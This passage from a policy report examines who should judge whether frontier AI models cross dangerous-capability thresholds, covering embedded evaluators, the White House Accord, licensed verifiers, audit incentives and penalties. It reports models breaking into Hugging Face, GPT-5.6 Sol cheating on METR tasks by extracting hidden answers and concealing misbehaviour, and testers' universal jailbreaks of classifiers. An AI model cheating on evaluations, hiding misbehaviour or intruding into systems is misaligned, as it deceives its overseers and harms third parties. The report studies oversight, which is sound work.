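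The American institute did this work under voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI says independent evaluations supplement those it runs under its Preparedness Framework. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a scheme, also voluntary, for the government to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

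Timing also limits these tests. Outside assessors have often received only a nearly finished model, although OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies about safety, that assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a nearly finished model is too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, and because much depends on the company's monitoring and procedures. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it wants to do the embedded work it recommends. But the models that broke into Hugging Face did include an unreleased one, and OpenAI's Critical threshold requires safeguards during development. Deciding just before release whether a model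 has crossed that threshold would miss the period when those safeguards matter most.

### Outside review under Anthropic's policy

Anthropic has the most detailed published rules for outside review of its reasoning. The company chooses the reviewers in consultation with its board, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the choice. Reviewers must know how tests can mislead. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there, and their income and reputation shouldn't depend entirely on companies like it.

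Anthropic sends reviewers the Risk Report within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, removing only what it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. It asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They can't reveal confidential information but are otherwise free to criticise both the report and Anthropic's conduct during the review.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a report before the board and the Trust receive it, so a critical review can arrive after the decision it criticises. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust complete theirs, and may later require this.

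A more serious flaw is that Anthropic has to commission a review only if it has itself found that a model in the report crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and if the public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. If Anthropic falsely denied that a model had crossed this threshold, it would also avoid the compulsory review that might expose the denial. The Trust can request a review at any time, though, and Anthropic has invited several that it didn't have to.

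A reviewer's judgement is limited even when the company cooperates, because the reviewer starts from the company's own argument. METR noted that Anthropic's February 2026 report relied heavily on evidence that the company had summarised but not published, including its internal research tests and a survey of how staff used its models. METR had seen some of this material through other projects. For a review of an earlier report, it had received internal documents and written answers and interviewed key employees. In February METR said publicly and directly that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion on automated research, but the policy allowed the company to keep that conclusion.

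Anthropic also commissions a compliance audit about once a year. The auditor checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but the policy explicitly excludes the correctness of the results from the audit.

The European Union's Code of Practice relies more on testing. Signatories must run their own tests and also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or they searched for a suitable evaluator and found none. The developer still judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. But the AI Act lets the European Commission conduct its own evaluation of a model and, as a last resort, make the developer restrict or withdraw it. This is the closest that current laws come to a binding outside decision, though the Commission would rule on whether the model posed a systemic risk, not on whether it had crossed a threshold in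 the developer's framework.

### Evaluators inside the company

An *embedded evaluator* works inside a developer for weeks or months, with access to systems and staff that outside testers rarely get. By contrast, *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR describing its early work with developers as pilots that lacked the formal arrangements and guaranteed access it thought evaluators needed.

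Anthropic and OpenAI promised embedded evaluators in September 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

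Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and practices. It can insist on narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted text. These terms seem to result from hard bargaining, since Reuters had reported days earlier that both companies wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August Risk Report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

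According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks. The company admits that the comparison is imperfect. The important difference for threshold findings is that a bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change course, while METR can only publish.

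OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Their terms differ a good deal. Under Apollo's, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), six people will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to leave confidential evidence out of the reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

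METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and set its own priorities within the access they agree on. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to examine how well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, which makes it look more like a contractor than an assessor.

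Critics think this falls well short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves each member of an assessor's team and can choose which staff they meet. The magazine isn't neutral, since its parent company is suing OpenAI, but others make similar complaints. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but agrees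 that it doesn't keep Altman's promise.

More access wouldn't give these assessors the authority to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The assessors at OpenAI are studying whether models misbehave and whether safeguards would catch the misbehavior, but nobody has asked them to decide whether the next model reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks. If METR concluded that one of Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold, Anthropic could disagree and carry on. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded work "may not amount to much" if findings carry little weight in a company's decisions.

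### The auditors in the White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is also too weak to settle whether a threshold has been crossed. Each company agreed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, who assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" (Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Because the company decides what is intended, an auditor could report that every control worked properly while the company denied a capability that called for stronger ones.

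The other commitments are internal controls, an internal team to check them, and an independent board committee that hears from the auditor and makes sure the company fixes any problems, which could give the auditor's criticism some force. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI now counts its four assessors towards its commitments under the Accord. A company can therefore apparently satisfy the auditor clause with assessors it chose, on terms it negotiated.

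The signatories accepted that it might later make sense to put these steps into law. The administration has also promised a report on AI's risks and opportunities, due in early February 2027.

### Licensed verifiers and the FRONTIER Act

An independent verification organization (IVO) would have more authority than an auditor under the Accord. The government would decide what outcome developers must achieve, such as an acceptably low risk of catastrophe, and license private IVOs to check whether developers achieve it.

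Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, included this model in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft they released on 4 June 2026. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* explains that CAISI would license the IVOs, which would test frontier models with their own tools instead of only checking the developer's paperwork. If a system broke the rules or posed an imminent threat, the IVO would notify the US Attorney General and the attorneys general of participating states, who could then ask a court to penalize the developer or order it to stop.

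The same two representatives introduced the draft's successor, the FRONTIER Act, in July. The most detailed summary is in Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a commentary that is wary of the bill. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly compliance audit. Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed IVO for continuing assessment. A company counts as very large if it has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the previous three years. The Department of Commerce would license the IVOs, and Fathom (2026) adds that the government could revoke an IVO's licence if its work proved unreliable.

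Under the bill, the IVO would judge whether the developer's published framework, if followed, would keep catastrophic risk acceptably low, including risk from the company's internal use of its models. This isn't quite the same as deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. An IVO could reject a framework whose thresholds were too high or whose tests were too easy, which no outsider can do under the state laws. But once it had accepted the framework, the developer would apparently still be the first to say whether a particular model had crossed a threshold, under the IVO's oversight.

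The IVO couldn't stop a release by itself either. The bill allows emergency restrictions when a catastrophic risk is imminent, subject to administrative review and limited court review. Fathom, which has campaigned for IVOs for two years and broadly welcomes the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps before a risk becomes imminent.

In mid-September, while the bill was still before Congress, OpenAI backed its requirement for independent assessment, though not the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who co-chairs the House's work on the subject, prefers mandatory review by a government agency and has said that third-party audits alone aren't enough. If the agency could refuse a release, his approach would come closer to having an outside body decide whether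 a threshold is crossed.

The states have gone no further. Connecticut's pilot is voluntary, and Virginia has only ordered a study.

### How the designs compare

| Arrangement | Who sets the standard | Who selects and pays the assessor | Access | Who can block release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK and US government testing | The developer, through its thresholds | Public bodies do the tests at public expense | Models before and after release | The developer |
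| Review under Anthropic's policy | Anthropic | Anthropic selects, with the Trust's approval | Risk Report, with redactions only for legal reasons | Anthropic |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer, subject to challenge by the AI Office | The developer selects | Enough for the tests | The developer, or the European Commission under the AI Act |
| METR inside Anthropic | METR, for its own assessment | Anthropic selects; METR takes no payment | Similar to an employee's | Anthropic |
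| OpenAI's four assessors | Agreed with each assessor | OpenAI selects | Narrower, and different for each | OpenAI |
| White House Accord | The companies | Each company selects | Not specified | The developer |
| Great American AI Act draft | CAISI | The developer selects and pays a licensed IVO | The models themselves | A court, if an attorney general asks |
| FRONTIER Act | The statute, as applied by the IVO | The developer selects and pays a licensed IVO | Continuing, including internal use | The federal government, in an emergency |
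| Connecticut pilot | The IVO, with the state's approval | The developer selects and pays one of up to five IVOs | Depends on the IVO's approved methods | The developer |

AI Frontiers points out that developers would typically select and pay their verifiers under the IVO schemes, which gives verifiers a reason to be lenient. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but it accepts free access to models and the accompanying computing. A company that disliked its conclusions could presumably withdraw both.

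Anthropic and OpenAI both published proposals for outside assessment in the weeks around the draft's release, and Fathom compares them. Fathom advocates a particular approach, so its rankings deserve some caution, but it identifies three real disagreements.

The proposals differ on who decides how safe a model must be. Anthropic's framework and the congressional draft would have CAISI set the required outcomes, and Fathom also prefers an outcome-based approach. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI set only the auditing method, so a company could pass a rigorous audit against a lax standard.

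The proposals also differ on who chooses the assessor. OpenAI would let each developer hire its own. Anthropic proposes licensing, pooled funding and safeguards against developers shopping around for a lenient assessor. Fathom wants licensed bodies to compete, although it accepts that competition suits voluntary verification better than the mandatory verification it favours for catastrophic risks.

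The biggest disagreement is over what happens when an assessor finds an unacceptable risk. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block or deter the model's deployment. OpenAI's blueprint gives the government an advisory role. Fathom considers some way of stopping a dangerous deployment essential but leaves its exact form open. Only Anthropic's proposal would let the government act against a release based on an outsider's finding without necessarily going through a court. This position is notable because Anthropic would be subject to those decisions, though it requires little of the company until a law exists.

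OpenAI's position may have changed since then. In September it backed a provision that would require an independent organisation to decide whether a company's safety protocols are rigorous enough, which goes further than checking an audit method. OpenAI hasn't said that anyone should be able to stop a release based on that decision.

### How sure an outsider can be

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express how much confidence an audit justifies. At AAL-1, which corresponds to the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's word, and looks more broadly at risks across the company. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading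 developers.

Auditors would take less on trust at AAL-3 and even less at AAL-4, the highest level, where they could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

A binding finding based on an AAL-1 audit would therefore do little against a developer that lies well. It might help that developer, because people will believe an official finding that a model is safe more readily than they believe the company. But it could correct wishful judgment. A developer that has fooled itself has no reason to hide its test results, and an outsider who doesn't dread the answer may draw a different conclusion from them. If wishful judgment is the more common problem, as Karnofsky's account suggests it could be, binding findings might be worth having well before auditors can detect deceit.

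### The case against outside decisions

Waiting for an outside body's decision could delay all developers, including those whose models are harmless. If a review took three months and each month's delay cost $15 million, a company would lose $45 million waiting to hear that its model was safe. Amuse on X warns that if only a few firms qualify as verifiers, the shortage could have the same effect as a ban. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office check each year whether the market had enough verifiers.

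Few experts are available to do this work. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR employees and another researcher investigated OpenAI. Mother Jones reports that they spent six days on site in total and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. An embedded team would need even more experts, but it could reduce the delay by studying a model throughout its training. This would also fit Brundage and colleagues' recommendation of continuous monitoring, since an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems.

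The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it remains notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. More staff wouldn't make the tests any better. An outside body would face the same unclear cases as developers, and a mistake in its method could affect every company it judged.

Secrecy is another obstacle. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture because evaluators may also work for its rivals, although it says it will generally try to share details when the stakes justify it. METR keeps its team at Anthropic separate even from METR researchers who work with the company on other projects. These precautions protect legitimate secrets, but a developer can also use them as a respectable reason to withhold something inconvenient. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive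 material to a few auditors on site, under strict confidentiality agreements. If the outside body's decision is to be binding, the law would also need to specify who settles disputes over access, since otherwise the developer can refuse it.

Having an outside body decide might also weaken responsibility inside the company. Staff may search less carefully for danger if they know somebody else will decide, and managers may treat outside approval as the end of the matter, particularly if it brings legal protection. A regulator could avoid some of this by making the company commit to its own finding first. If the outside body then regularly rated the company's models as more dangerous than the company had, the record would reveal a bias that no single finding could. The company should also remain free to be stricter than the outside body.

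The hardest objection to answer is that a government that can block a release can also punish a company it dislikes or approve a model it wants for itself. The June 2026 order suspending access to Anthropic's Fable 5 showed that Washington can act suddenly against one developer while similar models stay on sale. Published standards and a right of appeal would make such favouritism harder. The Great American AI Act draft went further by separating the powers, so that a licensed body would report the danger, an attorney general would bring the case and a court would decide. A developer would get a fair hearing, but the model might already be in use by the time it ended.

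## Whether outside assessors reach truthful findings

Most plans for outside assessment let the developer choose and pay the assessor. An assessor that wants repeat business has a reason to conclude that the model is safe, and even an honest one may lack the skill or access to find a hidden ability. The best evidence on the conflict of interest comes from a field experiment with polluting factories in India.

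### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Under the original system, most of these plants chose and paid their own private audit firm. The auditors were supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in the plant's air and waste water, and send the results to the plant and the state regulator. The rules barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years running, and they allowed the regulator to withdraw the certification of an auditor that filed false reports.

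*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements and presumably made up the results.

Together with the regulator, the researchers tried a different system at 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities in 2009 and 2010. They randomly put 233 plants into the new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

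- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

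The colleges also rechecked some plants in the old system without warning the auditors. There, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, they reported only 7% of readings above the limit, while the rechecks found 59%. The auditors' figures clustered just below the limit:

| Share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Rechecks |
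|---|---|---|
| Plants in the old system | 73% | 19% |
| Plants in the new system | 39% | 14% |

Clustering just below the limit doesn't prove dishonesty by itself, because a plant might aim to stay just within the limit. The rechecks ruled out that explanation in Gujarat, because the true readings didn't cluster there. Similar clustering in dangerous-capability scores would also be a warning sign.

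The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the improvement came from better incentives rather than better firms.

Average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in water pollution. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the experimenters' own research network, reports a 28% fall. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so other plants had little reason to clean up even when auditors reported their pollution truthfully.

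The researchers introduced the first three parts together, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Each year, roughly 30% of plants submitted no audit, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the old system, these included especially dirty plants. An AI developer might likewise refuse an assessment and accept the penalty rather than get a bad result.

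Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor without input from the plant or the regulator, and the plant pays a fixed price.

### When clients paid for credit ratings

Large, famous rating agencies had more reputation to lose than the auditors in Gujarat, but they made similar mistakes before the financial crisis of 2008. Banks paid the agencies to rate the safety of the mortgage bundles they put together. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to explain the crisis, concluded in 2011 that the agencies' failures were essential to it. Of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its highest rating in 2006, 83% eventually lost that rating. The commission blamed pressure from the firms that paid for the ratings, but also faulty computer models and too few staff.

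Research that Duflo and colleagues cite helps separate the effect of payment from honest error. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and one by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

Accounting had a similar scandal. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how Arthur Andersen earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. Congress responded in 2002 by putting auditors under the supervision of a private non-profit body, but companies still choose their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Such a body could catch sloppy work,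 but auditors would still want to please their clients.

### What could work with a handful of AI developers

Paying assessors from a central pool would be the easiest part of the Gujarat system to copy, because it works with any number of companies. Random assignment would be harder because it needs several eligible assessors. The experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year. If only three organisations could test a model's cyberattack abilities, and two were ruled out because they had recently worked for the developer, the draw would have one candidate.

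A regulator could still choose the assessor and bar the developer from dismissing it, which would remove the reward for being lenient. The assignment would have to last long enough for the assessor to learn how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest more than a year in complex industries. Koivula and Tlaie want developers to change assessors after a set period so that assessor and developer don't become too close, but there are so few assessors that a developer might soon have to return to its first one.

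Rechecks would in some ways be easier for AI, because a factory's emissions can change between visits, while a saved copy of a model stays the same. A second team could repeat a random fifth of the first team's tests on that copy and catch skipped tests or generous scoring. The final judgment would be harder to verify. The engineering colleges compared a number with a legal limit, but a threshold such as "significantly help" contains no number, so two honest teams with identical results might still disagree about whether the model had crossed it.

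Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative: an employer secretly changes something and sees whether an inspector reports it. An AI regulator could train a model to hide a harmless ability, such as solving an unusual kind of puzzle, and include it among the models it sends to assessors. If an assessor missed the ability, that would show its methods weren't good enough. The test wouldn't require anyone to agree first on what a threshold means.

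Accuracy bonuses would probably work best in exercises like this. An assessor may examine only two or three frontier models a year, and one disagreement with a recheck could be bad luck. Paying assessors for each danger they found would give them a reason to exaggerate.

### Who would pay the assessors

Koivula and Tlaie propose that the leading AI companies each pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. At 2025 spending levels, that would be roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, about as much as a large American company pays for its financial audit. An independent non-profit would run the fund and choose the assessors. The Frontier Model Forum would provide the initial money.

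A company would owe its contribution whatever the assessor found, so the payment would give it no new reason to deny a dangerous capability. The payment would also be small next to the $180 million cost of conceding in the worked example. But contributions would be voluntary, so a company that disliked the findings could stop paying. A law could make the payments compulsory or replace them with public money. The Great American AI Act draft, for instance, would have provided $100 million a year to build its programme of licensed verifiers.

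Central funding wouldn't remove every conflict of interest for assessors. Koivula and Tlaie point out that many qualified people come from AI companies and may still own shares they can't sell, and that others may hope for a job at a company they assess. Brundage and colleagues want assessors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between assessment and industry in either direction.

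A developer can also influence an assessor through the terms of access. In June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal team to approve publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions and understood that OpenAI was only checking for confidential information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

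### Insurance instead of auditors

AI Frontiers suggests requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated a danger would lose money paying for the harm, so it would have a reason to assess models carefully. It could charge more for a dangerous model or refuse to cover it until the developer added safeguards.

Insurers may also care about benefits that a single developer ignores. An article from the Institute for Law & AI, whose author works for an AI insurer, gives the example of fire insurance. Making one house fire-resistant also protects its neighbours, and a company that insures the whole street gains from that protection. An insurer that covered several AI developers would similarly gain from safety research they could all use.

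The worked example shows how insurance could give a developer a reason to build safeguards, and how easily this could fail. A model without safeguards has a 1% chance of contributing to a $10 billion attack, and $40 million of safeguards would remove 90% of the danger. An insurer responsible for the whole loss would have to charge at least $100 million to cover the model without safeguards but only $10 million with them. The developer would save $90 million in premiums by spending $40 million, so it would build the safeguards whether or not it admitted that the model had crossed a threshold.

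If the insurance covered only the first $1 billion of damage, the minimum prices would fall to $10 million and $1 million, and the developer would save only $9 million by adding safeguards. It would leave them out unless it had other reasons to build them. Compulsory insurance therefore needs very high limits to replace an auditor.

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) think insurers could offer businesses billions of dollars of cover for AI agents by 2030 if they worked together. The lead author works for an AI insurer, so this may be optimistic. They expect ordinary insurance to be insufficient for the most extreme risks, such as biological weapons and loss of control over AI. For these, they suggest catastrophe bonds, government support, and possibly an insurer jointly owned by the developers. But if taxpayers covered the largest losses, an insurer would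 have less reason to measure those risks well.

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, which are of little use for rare disasters. If the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack were 1%, there would be an 82% chance of going twenty years without one, and if it were 0.1%, a 98% chance. Twenty years without an attack would therefore give an insurer very little evidence about which figure was right, although the correct price would be ten times higher at 1% than at 0.1%.

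Trout and colleagues point out that AI also changes too quickly for past claims to be a good guide to future ones. They add that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments, so one fault could produce many claims at once. Insurers can absorb unrelated claims much more easily than the same number of claims from a single fault.

Insurers also struggle to find out what they are insuring. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, they can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised controls exist. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to check customers' security. This evidence concerns businesses that use AI. An insurer covering AI developers would have fewer companies to investigate, but their models would be harder to understand.

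Trout and colleagues propose that insurers set prices using tests of what an AI system does now, instead of waiting for claims. The assessor would then work for the insurer instead of the developer, which is a real improvement, but the tests would require the same scarce experts that auditors need. If the insurer relied on the developer's own finding to set the price, the developer would have another reason to deny a dangerous capability.

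### Three answers for one model

Reaching truthful findings can be hard even for METR, which accepts no payment for its risk assessments. One of its main measures is a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

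The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR says that none of these figures is a robust measurement. If a law had set a threshold at 50 hours, METR could have placed Sol on either side of it without an arithmetic error. Each way of scoring cheating has some justification. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, but it may have been able to do it honestly, and the ability to get around the rules may itself be dangerous.

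The estimates are also uncertain for reasons other than cheating. By January, METR (2026) had enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or longer. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval was still 2.3 times the estimate. In March, after correcting a mistake in its statistical model, METR (2026) reported that many other reasonable modelling choices would also change the results, and that most would lower the recent estimates.

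METR's own test failed, but it still concluded that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI abilities and other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but an outside assessor that has to use the developer's scores isn't providing a fully independent check.

METR also found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported Sol's attempts to cheat and conceal misbehaviour, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse misbehaviour. In July, the month after the evaluation, Sol and an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face. This doesn't prove METR's finding wrong, because METR had published no judgment on the threshold for cyberattacks. METR had also warned that ordinary testing before release can't show whether models are learning to evade a company's monitoring. Still, the break-in gave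 readers who had been reassured by the evaluation reason to regret it.

### What more time and access can achieve

For the Sol evaluation, METR had remote access to two versions of the model, one of them without its usual restrictions. It could also read the model's unedited reasoning, and it received written answers to some of its questions about risk. Access to a company's internal systems can reveal much more. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several vulnerabilities that were new to the company.

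Government testers have had similar success. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart unreleased versions of their classifiers. The testers found several ways to bypass the classifiers, including universal jailbreaks, and the companies used the results to strengthen their safeguards.

In each of these cases, the outsiders proved that a weakness existed, which takes only one successful attack. To show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, an assessor has to argue that nobody else would succeed either, even with better methods or more time. Three weeks of failed attempts would be much weaker evidence that the ability is absent than a single success would be that it exists. Outside assessors are therefore better placed to refute a developer's claim that its model is safe than to confirm it.

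The shortage of experts makes this worse. A commentary in Fortune (2026) says that most expertise in frontier AI safety is still inside the companies, and expresses hope that the FRONTIER Act would create an independent profession of engineers, security researchers and auditors. Building that profession would take years, and the quickest way to staff it would be to hire from the developers. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments still rely on public information and products.

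### Who should bear the doubt

Even with its own engineers and records and unlimited access to Astra, OpenAI could at first say only that it couldn't rule out the Critical threshold. An outside assessor with less access and less time will seldom be able to determine whether a model has a dangerous capability, but it can often judge whether the developer's evidence is good enough to rule the capability out. METR did this when it reviewed Anthropic's February report, and it didn't have to establish how dangerous Anthropic's models were.

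The regulator then has to decide what happens to a model that nobody can show to be either safe or dangerous. In the worked example, safeguards that cost $40 million prevent an expected $90 million of harm if the model has the ability, so they are worth requiring when the chance that it does is above 40/90, or about 44%. If an attack would cost $100 billion instead of $10 billion, the threshold falls to about 4%. A regulator that waited until an assessor thought the ability more likely than not would therefore act too late in both cases, especially the second.

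Delay requires stronger evidence because it costs more. If delay and lost business added $100 million to the cost of the safeguards, the total would be $140 million. In the $10 billion case, that would exceed the benefit even if the model certainly had the ability. In the $100 billion case, the safeguards and delay would be worthwhile if the chance that the model had the ability was above about 16%. A regulator could therefore require quick safeguards on modest suspicion, and hold back a model only when the possible harm was much greater or the evidence stronger.

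For the worst harms, uncertainty should therefore count against the developer. The developer also controls most of the evidence, so it can do the most to reduce the uncertainty by giving assessors time and access. The main objection is that assessors may soon be unable to rule out dangerous capabilities in any leading model, and their findings would then no longer distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones.

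That situation could last a long time, as it did for Anthropic after the company activated its ASL-3 protections. A regulator could shorten the wait by paying for the large trials that might settle the question. Every developer with a comparable model could use the answer, so no single company has enough reason to pay for a whole trial.

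## Penalties for false denials, and how the measures combine

A government can also make false denials more expensive, by catching more of them or punishing them more harshly, without making concessions any cheaper. In the worked example, conceding costs $180 million and a false denial costs $100 million on average. If *q*, the chance of exposure, rose from 0.2 to 0.4, a false denial would cost $200 million on average, and the developer would concede. It would still have to build every safeguard, and anyone its model harmed could still sue.

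Harsher punishment could have the same effect. If q stayed at 0.2, the developer's loss from exposure, F, would have to rise from $500 million to more than $900 million.

### What the law forbids developers to say

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban exempts statements made in good faith only if they were also reasonable under the circumstances, so a developer can still violate it by making an unreasonable statement that it sincerely believes.

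Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation and applies only to large developers. Amendments listed in a California Assembly analysis weakened the bill by adding the good-faith exception and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million. Neither maximum would change the developer's answer in the worked example. A $1 million fine adds 0.2 × $1 million = $200,000 to the average cost of a false denial, and a $10 million fine adds $2 million, both well short of the $80 million gap. The ban could still matter if an official finding of dishonesty drove away customers or helped other people sue.

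The ban also may not cover a developer's false denial that its model could help human hackers. It applies to statements about "catastrophic risk", which must involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, and a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that this leaves out attacks that a person directs, however large. If the ban didn't cover the denial, the state would have to argue that the developer had misdescribed its compliance with its framework.

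Developers can also avoid the penalty by making vague statements. Charnock and colleagues note that neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code of Practice specifies what a developer should disclose about models it uses internally, and a company that says little makes few claims that anyone can prove false. Commenters on the blog post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued about whether the ban on false statements would teach companies to say less about catastrophic risk. One thought it would do more good than harm as long as the law also required companies to make sufficiently detailed statements. That seems right, and it means the penalty's value depends on what the law requires companies to report.

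The European Union can impose much larger fines. Article 101 of the AI Act lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Grounds for a fine include giving the Commission misleading information and refusing to let it evaluate a model. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million. Adding that to F in the worked example would raise the average cost of a false denial to 0.2 × $1,100 million = $220 million, and the developer would concede. The Article covers negligent breaches as well as intentional ones, so it can also apply to developers that fool themselves. These powers began only in August 2026, so it is too early to know how willing the Commission is to use them.

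### Employees who have seen the evidence

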